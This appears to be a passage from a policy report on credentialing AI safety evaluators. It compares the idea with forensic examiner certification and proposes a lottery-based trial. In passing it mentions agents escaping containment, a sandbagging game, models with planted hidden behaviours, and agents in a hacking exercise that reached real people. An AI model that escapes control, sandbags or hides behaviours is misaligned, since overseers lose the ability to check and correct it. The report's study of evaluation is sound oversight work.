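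Checking the exam against later performance would take longer than the practical tasks are likely to stay in use. Suppose a certifier needs six months to write an exam, six months to test enough candidates and a year to judge their later work. It would get its first estimate of r after two years, and by then it would have replaced the practical tasks. This timetable may be optimistic, since Sherman and colleagues were still validating two short cybersecurity tests after six years.

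The certifier would therefore have to assume that each new set of tasks measured the same skills as the old one. It could test this by giving both sets to the same evaluators and comparing their rankings. Similar rankings would be a reason to apply an old estimate of r to the new tasks, but the certifier would first need a measure of good evaluation to calculate that estimate.

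## Can evaluators be credentialed before there is an agreed test?

A certifier could already credential evaluators in a few skills that an exam can measure, such as containing a model safely. It could not yet show that a certificate of general competence in frontier-model evaluation meant anything. The argument for waiting has three premises:

1. A credential informs clients about evaluators only if it tracks competence, so that better evaluators are more likely to hold it.
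2. Somebody has to show that it tracks competence, either with a test whose answers are known or from the results of holders' later work.
3. Neither kind of evidence exists for frontier-model evaluators.

If all three are true, a credential issued now would give clients false assurance.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise is true of skill, but clients also want to know whether they can trust an evaluator in other ways. A certificate could show that somebody has checked the evaluator's background, finances and arrangements for keeping secrets. NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, cites a submission arguing that government should help to credential AI auditors, partly because this could reduce the security risks of giving them access to systems. A developer could sensibly rely on such a certificate even if it didn't show how well the evaluator tests models.

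The second premise is that clients can't judge how much to trust a certificate unless someone has checked whether the exam favours better candidates. An exam written by thoughtful evaluators would probably favour them to some extent even without that check, but to an outsider a bad exam can look just as convincing as a good one.

The third premise is too broad, because examiners can already grade narrow skills such as statistics and containment. But nobody can yet grade an evaluator's overall judgement of whether a frontier model is dangerous, and auditing games are too expensive and unreliable for grading individuals.

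Whether the conclusion follows depends on how much skill clients infer from the certificate. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and evaluators find such flaws 60% of the time and never raise false alarms. After a clean report, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.90), or about 4.3%. A client who takes the certificate to mean that evaluators find 90% of flaws would put the chance at only 1.1%. The client would underestimate the danger by a factor of about four, even if every certified evaluator worked honestly.

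Without certificates, clients still have to choose an evaluator, and they judge by reputation, past employers and personal contacts. Nobody has tested those signals either. A certificate could therefore be useful even if it were only slightly better than guesswork, as long as clients treated it as no better than that.

### Forensic examiners had certificates before they had error rates

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a known person's print and decide whether the same finger made both. Police have used the method for more than a century, and American examiners could earn a voluntary certificate for decades before anyone ran a large study of how often they were right.

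In the meantime, a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the unit made one error in every 11 million cases, because it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US president's council of science advisers (PCAST), points out that he had assumed every mistake came to light.

The National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) described a largely unregulated field. Only three states required forensic laboratories to be accredited, certification of examiners was voluntary, and some certifying bodies seemed to lack stringent requirements. According to a passage from the report quoted in Lab Manager, a trade magazine, nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis could consistently link evidence to a specific person with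 a high degree of certainty.

The review committee nevertheless wanted to make certification compulsory, with written exams, supervised practice and proficiency tests. It did not think certification should wait for better evidence about examiners' methods. This is the best precedent for credentialing evaluators early, although the committee also called for research into those methods.

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger, and they made the other pairs difficult by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for similar prints.

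Fingerprint examiners declared a false match in six of 4,083 usable comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.1%, but wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches. Of the 169 examiners, 85% wrongly ruled out at least one true match, yet 65% of participants said they were not aware of having made this mistake since their training.

Certification predicted some differences in performance. The certified examiners, about 83% of the total, reached definite conclusions more often than the others and were no less accurate. They correctly identified more of the true matches and ruled out more of the pairs that did not match. But their rate of wrongly ruling out true matches was not significantly lower, and examiners wrongly declared a match too rarely for a useful comparison. The differences may have arisen because better examiners were more likely to become certified, rather than because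 training improved them.

Bitemark analysis shows how badly the same approach can go wrong. Forensic dentists could earn certification from a board that, according to the National Academies, required education, experience, and written and practical tests. Some of these dentists compared marks on victims' skin with suspects' teeth. PCAST found that false-positive rates in studies of such comparisons were typically above 10%, and that examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. Perhaps nobody can do this task, and if so, certification could not have made the dentists good at it.

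Before anyone had measured the error rates, a judge could not have learned from the two certificates that fingerprint comparison worked fairly well and bitemark comparison did not. PCAST's distinction between two kinds of validity explains why. A method has "foundational validity" if studies show that it can give accurate results, and "validity as applied" if a particular examiner uses it reliably. Certification can at most help with the second. In *Forensic Science in the Criminal Courts*, a presentation of its findings, PCAST explained that certification, accreditation and experience cannot establish that a method is reliable "because they don't actually test the method".

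PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but warned that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306, based on the 2011 study, or 1 in 18, based on another crime laboratory's study. The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had invented criteria for validity without showing that other scientists accepted them. It also disputed PCAST's claim that only proficiency testing could show that an examiner was reliable. The FBI may be right that other evidence, such as a review of an examiner's notes, can be useful, but reviewing notes cannot measure how often the examiner is wrong.

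Testing individuals seems worthwhile once a method works. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, asked 173 volunteers to compare bullets and cartridge cases, and found that a limited number of examiners made most of the errors. A certificate that excluded those examiners could prevent many mistakes. Nobody had checked the old certificates against examiners' error rates, so they could not be relied on to exclude the people who made the most errors.

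Evaluators are harder to test than fingerprint examiners were. A century ago, anybody could have tested examiners on prints from known fingers, whereas evaluators are still working out how to make realistic models with known flaws. Early certification may have delayed research into examiners' error rates by making them look qualified already. A mistaken identification after the 2004 Madrid bombing, along with criticism from courts and scientists, eventually prompted that research. A certifier of evaluators could guard against a similar delay by publishing a date by which it would either report error rates or withdraw the certificate.

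### Five substitutes for a general test

A certifier that did not want to wait could certify something other than general competence. The table compares five options.

| Substitute | What it certifies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Education and experience | The evaluator has studied or worked in a relevant field | She may have repeated the same mistake for years |
| Peer review of past evaluations | Other experts think her reports are sound | Reviewers may not notice what she missed |
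| Registration with published methods | She has disclosed how she says she works | Nobody competent may read the methods, or she may not follow them |
| Accreditation of organisations | Her employer validates its methods and takes part in proficiency tests | Validation may be superficial and the tests easy |
| Narrow certificates | She has performed a specific task whose answer the examiner knew | Clients may mistake it for general competence |

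Education and experience are the easiest to check and probably the least informative. In the 2011 fingerprint study, examiners had a median of ten years' experience, but the more experienced were not significantly more accurate. PCAST suggests this is because examiners rarely find out the right answer in real cases, so they cannot learn from their mistakes. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey in which 79% of forensic examiners could not give a source for their estimate of their field's error rate. Evaluators get equally poor feedback. Requiring a degree or a few years' work could keep out people with no relevant background, but requiring more than that would add little.

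Peer reviewers judge an evaluator's work rather than where she has studied or worked. They could notice that she used too few prompts or drew too strong a conclusion. To stop her from submitting only her best work, they could choose reports at random from a complete list, although developers would have to agree to release confidential ones. Even then, if a report is well written, reviewers may not realise that the evaluator missed a flaw.

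Repeating an evaluation is a more reliable check than reading a report of it. In the fingerprint study, no two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examiner would have caught all six errors. Ulery and colleagues also estimated that two examiners would both wrongly rule out the same true match only 0.85% of the time. Reviewers of AI evaluations could rerun a sample of the tests before seeing the original conclusions. Their mistakes might overlap more than fingerprint examiners' do, because evaluators often share benchmarks and software. Reruns would also take scarce time and need the developer's permission.

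If evaluators register and publish their methods, other people can judge their skill, even though registration does not certify it. NTIA argues that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on its quality, whether or not auditors have credentials. If an evaluator publishes how many attempts she gave a model and which tools it had, a rival can point out that she allowed too few attempts. In California's registry, auditors' right to redact trade secrets could weaken this check.

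An evaluator who published her best biology tasks might help an attacker, and developers might train future models on them. She could instead publish the procedure and its known weaknesses, and show the tasks to a few vetted reviewers. This would work only if some of those reviewers had the time and skill to raise objections. A small company choosing an evaluator would still need someone to interpret the methods for it.

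Accrediting organisations suits evaluation better than certifying individuals in one respect, because teams do most of the work. Laboratories are already expected under ISO/IEC 17025 to validate their methods before using them. An evaluation organisation could show, for example, how often its procedure finds hidden abilities in models prepared by somebody else. But it may not yet be possible to validate much of its work, and an accreditation body might settle for checking the paperwork. The National Academies warned that accredited laboratories may still make mistakes or fail to use the best practices.

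Proficiency tests are supposed to catch those mistakes, but test-takers may not want hard ones. PCAST reported that the president of the leading American test provider had said publicly that "Easy tests are favored by the community". If nearly everybody passes, the results look reassuring but do not distinguish good laboratories from bad ones. An organiser independent of the laboratories could set harder tests and publish the questions afterwards, as PCAST recommended.

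PCAST also wanted examiners to receive some test samples disguised as ordinary cases, because people often behave differently when they know they are being tested. This can be expensive. A Justice Department panel once estimated that one disguised test a year for each DNA laboratory would cost $500,000 to $1 million in total. Disguised tests might be easier to arrange in AI, where a developer could send an evaluator a model with a planted flaw as if it were a normal job. The evaluator's contract could disclose that this might happen without specifying when.

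Narrow certificates are the most promising option for individuals because an examiner can mark the answers. Someone who finds an open internet connection and stops an escaping agent has shown part of the skill a client needs. A certifier could start with containment and statistics and add other skills as tests become available. An American body that accredited forensic laboratories set a precedent by letting them add one discipline at a time, although another required a whole laboratory to qualify at once.

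The label on a narrow certificate matters because skill at one task does not establish skill at another. PCAST notes that an examiner who passes a test on DNA from one person has not shown that she can interpret a mixture from several people. Similarly, an evaluator who can contain a coding agent may be unable to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The label "Certified in containment of AI agents, 2026" would be much harder to misread than "certified AI safety evaluator".

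### What early credentials could cost

Even a well-designed scheme would take time away from evaluating. Suppose 200 people take a certificate that needs 300 hours of preparation, the lower end of what Chicago's teachers were told to expect. Their preparation would take 60,000 hours, or about 33 years of full-time work for one person. The certifier would also need experts to write and mark the exam, and many of the people best qualified to do this would be the ones it hoped to examine. Narrow certificates with short practical tests would take far less time.

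NTIA warns that credentials that are too strict, or controlled by too few bodies, could "artificially constrain the supply of evaluators". It expects the greatest shortage among people who are both highly qualified and fully independent of the companies they assess. Lower standards would produce more auditors but might make audits less effective. A voluntary certificate avoids most of this problem only while clients will still hire people without it. If developers or regulators began to require it, it could restrict entry as compulsory licensing does.

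NTIA also mentions bounties and competitions, in which anyone who finds a flaw can win a reward. Entrants do not need credentials, because the organiser can check the flaws they report. Competitions could also bring in self-taught people whom a certifier would overlook. But an entrant's failure to find a flaw does not show that the model is safe, so competitions can add to a professional evaluation but not replace it.

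Established evaluators would almost inevitably write the first rules, since nobody else knows enough. In American forensic science, the directors of accredited laboratories elected the main accreditation body's board, and the body's inspectors had to work for accredited laboratories. These insiders understood the work, but they had reasons to approve of methods they used themselves. A certifier of evaluators could give some board seats to statisticians, clients and people from other testing fields. PCAST similarly recommended that a committee of independent scientists and statisticians oversee forensic standards.

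Standards can also spread a mistake to everyone who follows them. In 2005, an expert group sponsored by the FBI advised examiners who compared hairs under a microscope not to use probabilities or population statistics. The group thought databases for such statistics were impractical, but examiners who followed its advice could not say how often two people's hairs would look alike by chance. Similarly, an evaluator who had learned only one approved way to draw out a model's abilities might miss those that the method doesn't reveal. Since methods change quickly, an exam should reward candidates for justifying their approach rather than for following a prescribed one.

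### Would access or independence matter more?

Stein and colleagues list competence as one of four things an auditor needs, along with independence, resources and access to evidence. A certificate addresses only competence unless its rules also cover the other three. Evaluators' skills could therefore improve without evaluations improving much.

Suppose an evaluator's access lets her detect at most half of a model's serious flaws. She finds 60% of those, and the public learns about 90% of what she finds, so 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27% of the serious flaws become public. If training raised her success rate from 60% to 80%, this would rise to 36%. If better access instead let her detect up to 80% of the flaws, it would rise to 43% without any improvement in her skill. These numbers are invented, and the best investment depends on which step is weakest.

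In experiments with auditing agents, the same AI agent found many more planted behaviours with the best tool than by chatting alone, which suggests that access can matter a lot. No one has run a comparable experiment on people that varies both skill and access, so nobody knows which matters more for human evaluators.

Access also affects how skilled evaluators can become. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that developing some elicitation methods requires trying them repeatedly on a specific model. They also argue that test designers need to be able to retrain a model if criminals will be able to do so after its release. Someone who has worked only with a public chatbot has had no chance to practise these methods. A certifier could give candidates full access to older models, but candidates might still need practice with newer ones.

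An evaluator's skill can be wasted entirely if the evaluator isn't independent. Evaluators may be tempted by repeat work, as Thurnherr and colleagues also warn, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from telling the public what they found, according to NTIA. Speakers at a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) called for legal protection for outside evaluators, who may face lawsuits or retaliation for testing a system without permission.

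Competence still matters, however. The UK's AI Security Institute is a public body that does not depend on developers for income, yet it let agents reach real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. At the Stanford workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said it was hard to build trust without a clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators were reliable, and in which areas. OpenAI already works with many evaluators and still seems to have some difficulty judging them.

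For evaluations that a developer commissions and controls, access and independence are probably more urgent problems than competence. Governments can address both now, without an agreed test of skill, by funding evaluators and requiring developers to give them access. Competence is more likely to be the main constraint for well-funded public institutes and for newcomers to the field. A certificate could also improve access if developers agreed to give holders more of it, but holders would have to show that they could protect the model and its secrets.

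### A trial that could show an effect

Researchers could test whether a certificate works by introducing it gradually, using a lottery to decide which evaluators who apply can start at once and which must wait a year. Every applicant would eventually get a chance to earn the certificate, which should make the delay easier to accept.

Before the lottery, each applicant would examine a set of models, some with planted flaws. They would examine a different set a year later, after the early group had finished but before the late group had started. Half of each group would get the two sets in the opposite order, in case one set was harder. Everybody would have the same tools, access and time. The people marking the reports would not know who had been certified, and the certifier would not know which flaws the researchers had planted, so it could not teach candidates to find them.

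Different comparisons would test the three claims about a credential.

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Holders perform better than non-holders | Scores of people who pass, people who fail and people who never applied |
| Earning the certificate made them better | Second-round scores of everyone offered it early and everyone offered it late |
| Clients receive better work | Evaluations commissioned by clients who can see a list of holders and by clients who cannot |

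To test the training effect, researchers should compare the entire early and late lottery groups, including people in the early group who dropped out or failed. Comparing only those who passed would bring back the selection effect that the lottery was meant to remove. Some people in the late group might start studying before their turn, which would make the certificate look less useful than it was.

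The late group also shows how much scores change without the certificate. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months, and the examiners repeated roughly 90% of their decisions. AI safety evaluators may be less consistent than that, and many will improve over a year just by working.

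Researchers would have to decide in advance how to treat answers such as "I cannot tell". *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) criticised how a study of handwriting examiners treated such answers. The examiners made 114 false matches in 3,713 decisions, an error rate of 3.1%, but leaving out inconclusive answers raised the rate to 3.6%. The difference could be much larger for AI safety evaluators, because a certification course might teach them to be more cautious. The trial should therefore report flaws found, false alarms and inconclusive answers separately.

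The main difficulty is finding enough people. Suppose evaluators find 60% of planted flaws on average, and their true ability has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If each round includes ten flawed models of similar difficulty, the trial would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement. Adjusting for first-round scores would reduce this to about 52. Detecting a 5-point improvement would take four times as many people, probably more than the field could supply.

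The trial would also be expensive. If each round had ten flawed and ten innocent models, and each person spent four hours on each model, 104 people would spend a total of 16,640 hours on the two rounds. At $200 an hour, the lowest rate implied by Lin and colleagues' payments to penetration testers, their time would cost about $3.3 million, not counting the cost of preparing the models. If they worked at the pace of the first round of the sandbagging game, it would cost about $27 million.

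It would be easier to recruit enough participants if the trial included people just entering the field from machine learning or security. Newcomers also have more to learn, so the trial would be more likely to detect a training effect. But a trial of newcomers could not show whether the certificate would help experienced evaluators.

Testing whether clients receive better work would take a second lottery, this time among clients. Government departments and companies commissioning their first evaluation would be good candidates, since they are least likely to know whom to hire. A random half would receive the list of certificate holders, and the researchers would plant flaws in some of the models that both halves sent for evaluation. If the clients with the list hired more certificate holders, but their evaluators found no more of the planted flaws than the other half's did, the certificate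 would be affecting who was hired but not the quality of the work.
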